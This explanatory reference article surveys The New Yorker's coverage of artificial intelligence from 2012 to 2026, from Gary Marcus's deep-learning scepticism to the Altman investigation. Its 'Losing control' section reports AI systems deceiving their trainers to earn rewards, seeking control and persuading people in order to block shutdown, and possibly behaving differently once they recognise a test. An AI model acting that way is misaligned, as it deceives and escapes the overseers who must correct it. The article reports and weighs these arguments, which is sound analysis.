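# The New Yorker's coverage of artificial intelligence, 2012 to 2026

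## The magazine and its first decade of AI coverage, 2012 to 2022

The New Yorker is an American magazine of journalism, essays, criticism, fiction and cartoons. Harold Ross and Jane Grant founded it in New York in 1925. Condé Nast now publishes 47 issues a year, and circulation was about 1.3 million in October 2025. The magazine's coverage of the present wave of artificial intelligence (AI) began in 2012 with short pieces on its website, moved on to long reported articles, and became frequent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

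The magazine is known for its fact-checking, which dates from Ross's time as editor, and for its long reported pieces, including Profiles, each an extended portrait of one person. David Remnick has been editor since 1998. The website carries much writing that never appears in print, and in 2014 the magazine expanded the site and put it behind a paywall. Remnick also hosts the New Yorker Radio Hour, a weekly radio show and podcast that the magazine makes with WNYC Studios. It began in October 2015 on 26 stations and later reached more than 345. The show consists mostly of interviews and personal stories and doesn't include readings of the magazine's articles, so its conversations about AI add to the printed coverage.

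This reference describes the magazine's articles through radio transcripts, interviews and published responses, and quotes them only where such sources do.

### The ideas at issue

Deep learning means training many-layered networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data. Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, explains it with the example of recognising handwritten digits. The network takes in the pixels of an image, passes them through layers of hidden units and produces an answer, such as 2 or 3. At first the answers are mostly wrong. A procedure called back-propagation then gradually adjusts the connections between units until a given image tends to produce the right digit. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used deep learning to get the best results yet on ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs. Their network had 60 million adjustable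 parameters and learned from roughly a million pictures in about a thousand categories.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Conn (2015), in *From The New Yorker*, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with introducing the concept. The intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in ability as AI improves itself, links the two ideas. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) gives the reasoning. Even a modestly capable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any cognitive task a person can do, might improve itself to pursue its goals better and quickly overtake people. It would also have a reason to get people out of the way, because they could switch it off.

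### Gary Marcus on the website, 2012 to 2014

The New York Times put deep learning on its front page on 24 November 2012. The next day The New Yorker's website ran a post by Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, with a question for a title: *Is "Deep Learning" a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?*

Marcus granted that the work was important and had immediate practical uses, but he questioned how much of intelligence it covered. He called deep learning "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines". It lacked ways of representing causal relationships, such as the one between a disease and its symptoms, and would probably struggle with abstract ideas like "sibling" or "identical to". It had "no obvious ways of performing logical inferences" and was a long way from drawing on general knowledge of what objects are and what people do with them. The most powerful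 systems, he wrote, used deep learning as one element among many, alongside statistical methods and deductive reasoning. He quoted the post at length six years later in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018).

Marcus made these claims in a single paragraph of the blog post, and his 2018 paper gives examples of what he meant. On causation, he notes that a network can easily learn that height and vocabulary are correlated across a population. It has much more trouble representing the reason, which is that children grow and learn words over the same years, so height and vocabulary increase together though neither causes the other. To illustrate abstract ideas, he invents the word "schmister", meaning a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears that definition once can say whether they have a schmister. The deep-learning systems of the time had no mechanism for learning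 from a definition and worked best with thousands or millions of examples.

On this account, systems fail at inference because they cannot represent meaning well enough. "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" contain the same words, and a system that cannot represent the difference cannot work out who is leaving whom. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had also collected questions about everyday knowledge that people answer without any training, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, or whether pushing a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or the pin. As far as Marcus knew, nobody had tried to answer such questions with deep learning.

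Much of this confidence comes from an experiment he ran in 1997. He trained small networks on a very simple rule, which was to return the number they were given. He wrote the numbers in binary, with one unit per digit, and used only even numbers for training. The networks then handled some new even numbers correctly, such as 6 and 14, but failed on every odd one. Given 15, a network returned 14. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last output unit had never been on during training, and nothing in the data indicated that it ever should be. Adding hidden units or layers did not help. A person who understands "identical to" does not make this mistake, which is presumably why the phrase appears in the 2012 post.

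By 2018 Marcus could also cite other people's tests of much larger networks. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had added distracting sentences to the passages in a reading test, and average accuracy across sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. When a team at the company Vicarious changed the height of the paddle in the video game Breakout, a system that had played the game well failed.

He concluded that many of the concerns in his 2012 post remained valid. But he was not the best judge of his own forecast, which was vague. He wrote "likely to face challenges" and "a long way from" without giving a date or a test that a system could pass. The 2017 experiments were good evidence about the networks of that time, but language models built on deep learning now handle the carrot and polyester shirt examples without difficulty.

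The post figured in disputes among researchers for years. In November 2018 Marcus shared an interview in which Yoshua Bengio, one of deep learning's pioneers, said that the field had to extend the technique to reasoning and causality. By Marcus's account in Nautilus, Yann LeCun, another pioneer and then Facebook's chief AI scientist, responded that Marcus hated deep learning and had no right to criticise it because he did not develop algorithms himself. Marcus denied hating deep learning and called the other charge absurd. He also said that, so far as he knew, The New Yorker was the first place where anybody had said that deep learning would not be a panacea.

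None of the passages Marcus quotes from 2012 are about the dangers of AI. He took up that subject in October 2013, in a piece for the website called *Why We Should Think About the Threat of Artificial Intelligence*. It was prompted by James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, which argued that any sufficiently complex system with goals will tend to protect itself and acquire resources. Marcus was doubtful, because the AI of the day had no such drives. But he conceded that machines' goals could change as the machines got smarter, and he thought Barrat was right to raise the question.

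In January 2014 Marcus criticized the hype about AI again. *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again* opens with a list of recent enthusiasms at the Times: the deep-learning story, the use of I.B.M.'s Watson computer as a chef, quantum computation, and a front-page report on "brainlike computers" that learn from experience. Another 2014 piece, *What Comes After the Turing Test?*, looks for a better measure of machine intelligence than Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Marcus cites the piece in his 2018 paper, where he urges AI researchers to return to how people understand stories. In one test he proposes in that paper, a machine would watch any video and say who the protagonist is and what that person wants.

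Scepticism about the technique is compatible with concern about its effects, because a system's weakness makes it dangerous when it controls something important. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat–Yet*, a Wall Street Journal article, Marcus (2014) put the existential threat many decades off but said that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had a point in raising it. He was more immediately worried that people were already giving automated systems a great deal of power and control.

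### The profile of Nick Bostrom, 2015

The magazine's first long treatment of existential risk from AI was *The Doomsday Invention*, a Profile of Nick Bostrom by the staff writer Raffi Khatchadourian. The Browser's *Nick Bostrom, Fingerprints, Cynthia Payne…* (2015), a daily list of recommended reading, dates it to 16 November 2015 and lists it at 12,400 words. It ran in the annual Tech Issue with the magazine's first interactive illustration, according to *The New Yorker* by HunterGatherer, the studio that designed the artwork. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a year earlier had published *Superintelligence*, a best-seller that Musk and Bill Gates praised.

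The argument that Khatchadourian presented to general readers starts with the stakes. A passage that Conn quotes describes Bostrom's interest in extinction as "in risk, like an insurance agent's". An insurer multiplies the chance of a loss by its size. Bostrom considers the loss from human extinction close to infinite, so even a tiny reduction in its probability is worth almost infinitely much. No one can look up that probability in the historical record. The Browser picked out the line "It is impossible to endure extinction twice," which points to the reason: a species that still exists has no extinction in its past, however great the danger has been.

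*Barbied Wire*, a NextDraft newsletter item, quotes the article's statement of the claim that true AI might pose a danger greater than any earlier technology, "even nuclear weapons", and that without careful management "humanity risks engineering its own extinction". This could happen through an intelligence explosion. According to the article, as Conn retells it, Bostrom had planned a book on every existential risk, natural and man-made, but the chapter on AI began to dominate the rest.

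The insurance argument is too broad. If the possible loss is nearly infinite, the argument would justify the same precautions whether the chance of that loss is one in ten or one in a billion, and it would apply to asteroids as well as to computers. The claim that machines could escape human control is specific to AI, and researchers disputed it.

One of them, Geoffrey Hinton, appears in the Profile. By then at Google, he gave the keynote at a Royal Society meeting in London that Bostrom also attended, and Khatchadourian watched the two men talk. *Horikoshi among us today* (2015), a blog post, reproduces the scene. Hinton said he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good, and Hinton replied that political systems would use it to terrorise people. His pessimism then was about governments,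 but eight years later Remnick introduced him on the Radio Hour, in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, as a man with "very serious concerns" about what AI itself can do.

Other researchers were less gloomy and more dismissive. Even *Nick Bostrom speaks to The New Yorker*, a notice from the speakers' bureau European Speakers, acknowledges that many prominent researchers found his views implausible or a distraction from nearer moral problems. Undark gives two examples. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote that many researchers placed superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The philosopher Luciano Floridi told readers of Aeon that they should "not lose sleep" over it. Such critics pointed out that existing AI could drive a car or win at "Jeopardy!" but was good only at specific tasks like these, and they saw no path from it to a machine that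 redesigns itself.

Etzioni also criticized Bostrom's evidence on timing, which came mainly from surveys of AI researchers, and countered it with a survey of his own. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had objected to polling researchers and then polled researchers himself. Their main complaint was that he had passed over the book's explanation of the danger, which was the reason for its influence and had little to do with dates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Berkeley nonprofit that works on AI risk, sided with them and called Etzioni's summary of the survey inaccurate (MIRI 2016).

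MIRI had a similar exchange ten months before the Profile. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had written that AI was a tool, not a threat, and the philosopher John Searle had criticized *Superintelligence* in a review. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) praises Brooks for dispelling myths about current technology and Searle for drawing out ambiguities in the concept of mind, but objects that both men "scarcely intersect" with Bostrom's ideas.

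The complaint has some merit. Etzioni was arguing about when superintelligence might arrive, while Bostrom and Russell were arguing about what would happen if it did and how long it would take to prepare. They had never said it would arrive soon, so arguing that it wouldn't was a weak reply. In a passage that *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes, Russell made a comparison with nuclear fusion, where researchers treat containing the reaction as one of the primary problems of their field. But fusion researchers know what they have to contain, whereas in 2015 nobody knew what a superintelligent system would consist of. A critic could reasonably doubt that safety work done so early would fit the eventual machine.

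The organisations that shared Bostrom's concerns liked the article. His own Future of Humanity Institute published a brief, proud notice, *The New Yorker's article about Nick Bostrom*, which mentioned that Khatchadourian had been nominated for a National Magazine Award in profile writing. Ariel Conn, writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, called the article "a highly recommended read" the day after it appeared. Neither institute was neutral, since Bostrom also sat on the Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board, and Conn was pleased that the article quoted that institute's own Max Tegmark. Still, their approval is decent evidence that Khatchadourian had stated the argument in a form its supporters accepted.

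This was a lot of attention for a very small field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a charity evaluator's survey from that August, put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Musk had just given the Future of Life Institute $10 million to pass on to researchers. The year had opened with that institute's conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. Conn (2015), in *2015*, was delighted to report that it closed with a Washington Post article arguing that the movement for beneficial AI had gone mainstream. It is unclear how much the Profile contributed to that. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, and *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a book chapter on its history, counts superintelligent AI among the ideas that the institute brought to best-seller lists and to the United Nations.

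### Tad Friend on Altman and on fear, 2016 and 2018

OpenAI was founded in December 2015, a month after the Bostrom Profile, and within a year the magazine had profiled one of its founders, Sam Altman. When the staff writer Tad Friend wrote the piece in 2016, Altman was better known as the head of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young companies. The piece was mainly about start-ups and Altman's ambitions for them. AI was one ambition among several, and it took up a much smaller share of the piece than of the magazine's 2026 investigation of Altman as OpenAI's chief executive.

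Friend returned to the subject in 2018 with the essay "How Frightened Should We Be of A.I.?" This time he wrote entirely about risk, as Khatchadourian had, but he did not organise the essay around a single thinker's theory. In 2021 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang directly challenged the theory Khatchadourian had described, arguing in the magazine against the idea that computers will make themselves ever smarter.

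## Sceptics and believers in its pages since ChatGPT

Writers for The New Yorker disagree about whether language models understand anything, whether they will keep improving, and whether people could lose control of them. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are deep-learning systems that have learned to predict text. Chiang's 2021 essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, came out well over a year before ChatGPT, but writers arguing about control since then have kept returning to its subject, whether computers could improve themselves.

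### Self-improving machines

Chiang criticized the idea of an intelligence explosion. According to The Mac Observer's *The Singularity*, he compared it to an ontological argument, which tries to prove God's existence from the definition of God. In the version he described, a person with an I.Q. of 300 can solve many problems, including how to raise someone's I.Q. from 300 to 350. Chiang saw no reason to believe that intelligence works like this, since a brilliant person may not know how to make anyone else more brilliant.

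Defenders of the idea sometimes say that engineers could make a system smarter without fully understanding it. Chiang thought this implied hidden "intelligence knobs" that somebody only has to find. He wasn't impressed by extra speed either. An AI as good as an average programmer, on a computer a hundred times faster, would do a century's work in a year, and he compared that to locking an average person in a room for a hundred years with one programming task. He also doubted that anyone could keep optimising a system for every situation at once, including ones it has never met. He thought self-improvement does happen, but at the level of human civilisation. De Vries, a critic of the essay, mostly agrees with him about that in *Until Its Time Comes*.

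The software developer cowtrix, in *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, went through the claims one at a time and argued that if a jump from 300 to 350 sounds impossible, a jump to 301 sounds less so, and fifty of those make up the difference. This reasoning fails if the steps shrink. If the first step adds one point and each later step adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches two points, however many steps there are. The outcome depends on whether improvements get harder to find faster than the system gets better at finding them, and neither writer had data on that.

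Cowtrix has a better answer about the knobs, which is that machine learning has one, computing power. Over decades, researchers had found that adding more of it worked better than their cleverest ideas about how to build an AI, and they did not need to understand the resulting networks. A model can use about as much hardware as its owners can buy, whereas a person cannot add a second brain.

Matthew Hutson described other ways of improving AI when he covered the same subject for the magazine in 2023, in "Can We Stop Runaway A.I.?" Interviewed for WhoWhatWhy's *Are We Creating the Species That Will Replace Us?*, he explained that researchers already use AI to improve AI. In neural architecture search, algorithms look for better algorithms. In meta-learning, a system learns how to learn, much as a student benefits from advice on how to study. Hutson said a feedback loop would begin once AI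 was as good as people in most domains, because programming AI is one of those domains. He acknowledged that AI might never get that far, though he saw no sign of it slowing down.

The locked room also leaves out the ability of identical neural networks to share what they learn. Geoffrey Hinton explained this to Joshua Rothman, then the magazine's ideas editor, who profiled him for its AI issue in November 2023. In the interview, which WNYC Studios broadcast, Hinton described 10,000 copies of one network, each processing different data. When one copy learns something, the others can adjust their connections to match, and then they all know it. People can't do this, because no two brains have the same wiring. A group of such copies is much closer to Chiang's civilisation than to his solitary programmer. Chiang was probably right that improvement is collective, but that is weaker evidence against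 an intelligence explosion than he supposed. Nobody yet knows whether the process would level off.

### Blurry copies and auto-complete

Chiang's next argument, in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (February 2023), was about what language models are. It uses the example of Xerox photocopiers that compressed the images they scanned. Lossless compression lets a computer restore the original exactly, while lossy compression, which JPEG files use, saves more space by discarding detail. Althouse (2023), under the same title, quotes a passage in which Chiang says that blurry printouts would have done no harm, because everyone would have known not to trust them. The problem was that the copiers printed numbers that were "readable but incorrect".

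Chiang argued that ChatGPT does something similar to the text of the web. It keeps much of the information but loses the exact words, and the loss doesn't show because its answers are grammatical. Mishra (2023), in *ChatGPT as a blurry jpeg of the web*, quotes his explanation of how gaps are filled. A program that has lost a pixel averages the pixels on either side. Similarly, in Chiang's account, when ChatGPT is asked to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, it finds two points in a space of words and writes what lies between them. Jerz (2023), in *ChatGPT is a blurry jpeg of the web*, shows him comparing "hallucinations", the plausible falsehoods that chatbots produce, to the photocopier's wrong numbers.

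Chiang then asked whether the model might still have real knowledge. As evidence against this, he noted that the models of the time failed at arithmetic that children learn in elementary school. Arithmetic was a good test because a rule is the most compact summary of a set of examples, so a program that had worked out addition would not need to remember any sums. Chiang argued that ChatGPT seemed to understand economics because it paraphrases. With words, he wrote, "lossy compression looks smarter than lossless compression". A program that quoted web pages word for word would strike people as a slightly better search engine, whereas one that rewords them looks like a student who has grasped the material.

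A week later, a computer scientist objected in Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) that a JPEG was the wrong kind of compression to compare with a chatbot. The shortest program that produces a text exactly can have two parts. The first describes a set of texts that would have done equally well, such as every good Wikipedia article on a topic, and the second picks out the exact text from that set. A JPEG approximates the original, while a chatbot needs only the first part and can then choose any member of the set at random. The post compares this to taking the water out of orange juice and adding different water later. No algorithm can find the ideal first part in every case, so there will be mistakes.

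This is a good description of how a chatbot answers an essay question, but it fits facts less well. A battle has only one correct date, however many ways there are to write an article about it, and a model that gives a different date has lost information in the way Chiang described.

Hinton agreed with the sceptics that language models predict the next word, but he concluded that doing this well requires understanding. When Rothman told him that writing felt deliberate and top-down, Hinton asked him to think about being halfway through a sentence, when a word comes to mind because it fits. Writers can't say exactly how they found the word, but choosing it draws on more or less everything they have ever learned. Hinton thought the same was true of a machine that chooses well: "To do auto-complete properly, you have to understand how the world works." Rothman had prepared for the profile with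 an online course in linear algebra, expecting AI to be "just statistics", but he came away more impressed.

Scott Alexander made a related argument in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* in February 2026. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. In the same way, you can't tell what goes on inside a model from the fact that training rewards it for predicting tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Alexander's example is research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude has to count the characters it has used and compare the count with the width of the line. The researchers found that it represents these quantities as spirals in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the spirals. Nobody designed this counting mechanism, and it is poorly described as interpolation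 between remembered texts.

Chiang's arithmetic example is out of date. AGI Friday's *Copium Copitatus Omnia Copium*, a newsletter from June 2026, points out that models now do such sums reliably, though developers first had to let them reason step by step and use tools. It adds that people need the same help. In *Contra Chiang on Machine Consciousness*, Henry Shevlin complained that anyone who relied on the JPEG comparison would have struggled to foresee reasoning models or new mathematical proofs. That seems right, since a blurred copy of the web has no obvious way to contain a proof that nobody had written.

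### Did progress stall?

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, wrote *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* for the magazine in August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5. He asked whether the AI of that summer was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". The bosses of AI companies had been making enormous claims, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. But GPT-5 was only somewhat better than its predecessors, and worse at some things. More than 4,000 people signed a petition to get an older model back.

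He had a technical reason for asking. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved so much because OpenAI made them larger and gave them more text in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of writing. Some time after GPT-4, this brought smaller improvements. The companies turned to post-training, which refines a pre-trained model for particular kinds of task. Newport compared pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. Marcus told him that he didn't hear many companies saying the 2025 models were much more useful to them than the 2024 ones, even though the newer models scored better on benchmarks.

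The question was reasonable, and The Conversation's *GPT 5 has AI just plateaued* (2025) had also raised it a few days after GPT-5's release. But one reader of Newport's site noticed that his evidence was only about language models, though his title was about AI. The reader wrote that human brains do many things AI can't, and do them without magic, so better machines must be possible even if language models had reached their limit.

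This type had not reached its limit. In February 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that coding agents, models that write and run software on their own, "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In March, Kirgis (2026) reported in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* that the first models had come close to human level on SimpleBench, a set of simple reasoning questions. Their scores had doubled in a year and a half, but Kirgis warned that developers can tune models to such tests in ways that don't carry over to other work.

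Newport may well have been right that the gains had moved to post-training, but he wrongly inferred that post-training could only produce small, narrow improvements. The reasoning models he listed, such as o1, were early members of the family that later did serious mathematics.

Some sceptics argued that AI's mathematical results were less impressive than they looked. In 2026 an AI disproved Paul Erdős's roughly 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The newsletter AGI Friday quotes at length from Marcus's post on the result, which quotes Newport and others. They argued that mathematicians had believed the conjecture and tried to prove it, while the model could keep working through unpromising routes to a counterexample. They suggested that AI might simply have an advantage with "certain styles of problem". AGI Friday asks whether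 they would change their minds if AI solved a problem in another part of mathematics.

Five months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The result proved a statement that most mathematicians had thought true, rather than providing a counterexample. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's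 account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The result counts against Marcus's 2012 complaint that deep learning had no obvious way to perform logical inferences. The method partly fits his expectation that the best systems would combine deep learning with other techniques, since Lean's checker follows explicit rules of the traditional kind. But Claude and Alpöge still had to find the proof for Lean to check. Marcus's expectations about timing have also changed. In 2014 he put the existential threat from AI many decades off. By June 2026, according to AGI Friday, he was defending an estimate of five to ten years for AGI against a shorter one.

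Marcus's remark to Newport about usefulness has held up better than the forecasts. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. When graded by hand, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

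One organisation's tasks are a small sample, but the weaknesses resemble those the mathematician Daniel Litt had described in September. In *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), he called some of the AI results impressive but said that models still struggled to build theories and identify the right questions. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not evidence that models can identify such questions, because Riemann had posed that one in 1859.

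### Losing control

Hutson argues that controlling an AI is a worry even if the machine has no bad intentions and isn't very clever. A household robot told to fetch coffee as quickly as possible might go through a wall or step on the cat. No list of instructions can cover every exception, and a more capable system is better at finding the loopholes. Hutson also describes what he calls the dog treat problem, in which a system rewarded for pleasing its trainers may learn to deceive them, much as a pupil can learn to pass a test without learning the subject. And because people disagree about values, he asks whose values an AI would be following even if it followed them perfectly.

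Hinton argued that an effective AI must be able to set itself sub-goals, just as anyone who wants to fly back to the United States first has to get to an airport. Getting more control is a sub-goal that helps with almost every other goal. Hinton expected AI to discover this quickly and conclude that it should stop people from interfering. He thought disconnecting it from the physical world would be no protection, because it could persuade someone to act for it.

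He answered the objection that machines don't want anything with the example of a chess program, which has no ego but still tries to win. The example doesn't fully support his argument, because no move on a chessboard gives the program power over its owner, and so it has no reason to seek any. Only systems with broad goals and the means to act in the world pose this danger. There were few of those in 2023, but the coding agents that Karpathy described are a step toward them.

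Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, thought that people were making the problem harder by the way they talked about it. According to the subheading of his 2023 New Yorker essay, *There Is No A.I.*, there are ways to control the technology, "but first we have to stop mythologizing it". Chiang made a similar remark that June, recorded by Simon Willison, that choosing a phrase other than "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s might have avoided a lot of confusion. If there is no mind in the machine, attention can go to the companies that build it and the people who use it. Chiang had already made this point on Ezra Klein's podcast in 2021, when he said that most fears about technology were really fears about what capitalism would do with it, as Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.

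That is a useful correction to some of the more excited writing about AI, but Hutson's robot would step on the cat whatever anyone called it. Such behaviour is also hard to test for in advance. Kirgis describes an Anthropic report in which Claude Opus 4.6, after a long search during a web-searching test, began to suspect that somebody had constructed the task. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently when it isn't being tested.

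Hutson and Hinton were both pessimistic about stopping AI development. Companies stand to make trillions of dollars, and no country wants to pause while its rivals carry on. Hinton told Rothman that it wasn't unreasonable to think people would be better off without AI, but that it was "far too late". With climate change, he said, everyone at least knows what a solution would look like. Rothman found this alarming but still thought AI was worth it. He said that if people are smart enough to build the technology, they can hopefully control it.

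By 2025 Rothman sounded less sure. In WNYC Studios' *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*, a Radio Hour episode about his essay "Are We Taking A.I. Seriously Enough?", he told Remnick that he was "pretty freaked out". He imagined one future in which AI learns to improve itself and events move too fast for anyone to intervene, and another in which progress is slow enough for parents, teachers and legislators to decide what they will accept. He was thinking of smartphones, which schools were only then starting to ban. He returned to the first possibility in a 2026 column, "Can A.I. 'Go Rogue'?"

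The same episode discussed a different kind of believer, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Stephen Witt, who had written about Nvidia for the magazine, said that Huang thought Hinton was being ridiculous. When Witt pressed him about the risks, Huang started screaming. Huang held that arguing against AI was as pointless as arguing against electricity. But Hinton also thought that nobody could stop AI, so this was hardly a reply to him.

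### Minds and art

Some sceptics make claims that no proof or benchmark could refute. In June 2026 Chiang published an essay in The Atlantic arguing that AI is not conscious. Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word* summarises his main example. A language model given the opening of a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan will write the rest, but nobody supposes that it has created two conscious people. In the same way, if the characters are a helpful chatbot and a user, the chatbot is still fictional even when a person types the user's lines.

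The Intrinsic Perspective's *Don't dethrone consciousness* objects that Chiang's case relies on denying that language models are intelligent, as well as denying that they are conscious. Evidence from 2026 strongly suggests that they are intelligent, at least if intelligence means the ability to solve hard and unfamiliar problems. But it has little bearing on whether they are conscious, since a system might prove theorems without experiencing anything.

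Chiang's argument about art is mostly about value too. He made it on the magazine's website in August 2024, in "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art", and expanded on it in an interview, *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (Erickson, 2025). He sees art as a concentrated form of intention, which generative AI dilutes by turning a small input into a large output. He imagines a machine that produces a deeply moving picture at every press of a button. He doesn't believe that anyone could respond with rapture to every picture, because they would know that another was always available. Chiang would agree with an enthusiast who said that no measurement could tell these pictures from the ones in a museum, but he would add that part of a painting's value lies in what the viewer knows about how it came to exist.

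Chiang's second thought experiment is about authorship. Someone types an idea for a novel into a kiosk, and a librarian behind it finds the closest existing book, changes the names and hands it over. Chiang says the customer has not written a book and is a plagiarist, even if the original is out of copyright. He accepts that a language model's output may be further from its sources, but doesn't think that changes the ethics. This is the weakest part of his argument, because distance from the source is a large part of what separates plagiarism from influence.

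He is more persuasive about control. Photoshop gives an artist many ways to alter an image, while a short prompt gives very few, so the machine makes nearly all the choices. He applies the same standard to scholars, who he thinks do good work only if they think about every sentence. But his objection is to short prompts, and it is weaker when someone spends weeks with a model, rejecting most of its output and rewriting the rest.

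## Reporting on the frontier labs and their leaders

Bostrom and Chiang could argue about AI without discussing any particular company. That became harder after ChatGPT, because a few firms were now making the decisions that the arguments were about. The magazine's reporters turned to these frontier labs, which build the most capable models, and to the people who run and supply them. The main example is Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 investigation of Sam Altman of OpenAI.

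### Nvidia and the hardware

Stephen Witt covered the industry's chips, first in a profile of Nvidia and its co-founder Jensen Huang for the magazine and then in a book, *The Thinking Machine*. In April 2025 he told Remnick, in an interview that WNYC Studios broadcast, how a maker of video-game equipment had come to dominate AI hardware. Nvidia's chips split a mathematical problem into many pieces and solve them all at once. This turned out to suit neural networks very well, which surprised even Nvidia. Alex Krizhevsky built his 2012 network in his bedroom with two retail gaming cards, and other researchers followed his example.

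Witt thinks AI would be about ten years behind without Nvidia. That estimate seems high, since Krizhevsky's result would have given any other chipmaker a strong reason to build something similar. But Witt also says rivals have tried and mostly failed, either because their chips are too slow or because researchers would have to rewrite a million lines of code to use them.

Witt also covered trade and politics. The United States bars Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to China, which Witt thought left room there for competitors such as Huawei. In January 2025 Nvidia lost $600 billion of its market value in a day, after the Chinese model DeepSeek performed very well using older Nvidia chips. The shares recovered within weeks.

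Witt learned less about risk, although he asked Huang about it in every interview. The outburst he described to Remnick came after he showed Huang a 1964 clip of the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke talking optimistically about machines becoming smarter than people. Huang replied, swearing, that he had never read Clarke's books. Readers learn something about Huang from this exchange, but it doesn't help them judge whether Hinton is right.

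The New Yorker had also begun to examine the labs' claims about their products. In *How Should We Approach A.I. in 2026?* (2025), a podcast from the magazine's autumn festival, Charles Duhigg, Cal Newport and Anna Wiener compared those claims with what the technology could do.

### The Altman investigation

Farrow and Marantz spent over a year on "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", which runs to about 16,000 words, and talked to more than a hundred people close to Altman in some way. When they discussed it on the Radio Hour, in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Remnick mentioned six conversations with Altman himself, and Farrow spoke of more than a dozen in the final fact check. OpenAI was a new nonprofit when Tad Friend profiled Altman in 2016. While Farrow and Marantz's article was in production, the company kept closing record funding rounds, the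 latest of about $122 billion, and they had to keep updating the figure.

They began with the week in 2023 when OpenAI's board fired Altman for not being "consistently candid" and then took him back. Ilya Sutskever, who had worked with Krizhevsky and Hinton on the 2012 network, was on that board. He had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI. By 2023 he did not think Altman should have "his finger on the button". He collected about seventy pages of internal Slack messages to show why, and was nervous enough about Altman to send them as disappearing messages.

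People in Silicon Valley had wondered ever since what Sutskever saw. Farrow and Marantz found that his memos, and the notes of Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, recorded an accumulation of smaller incidents rather than a single decisive act. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes the list in *OpenAI #16*: Altman purportedly offered the same job to two people, told contradictory stories about who would appear on a live stream, and dissembled about safety requirements. Sutskever concluded that such conduct "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". On the radio, Farrow added that colleagues had heard Altman claim to be a champion ping-pong player, then found he was one of the worst in the office. Altman said the claim was probably a joke.

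### Allegations and replies

OpenAI's leaders once discussed a "countries plan", under which governments, including those of China and Russia, would compete to pay for its technology. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, said that co-founder Greg Brockman wanted to set up a prisoner's dilemma. Every country might be better off if none paid, but no country could safely refuse while its rivals were paying. Executives raised the plan with at least one potential donor but dropped it after several employees talked about quitting.

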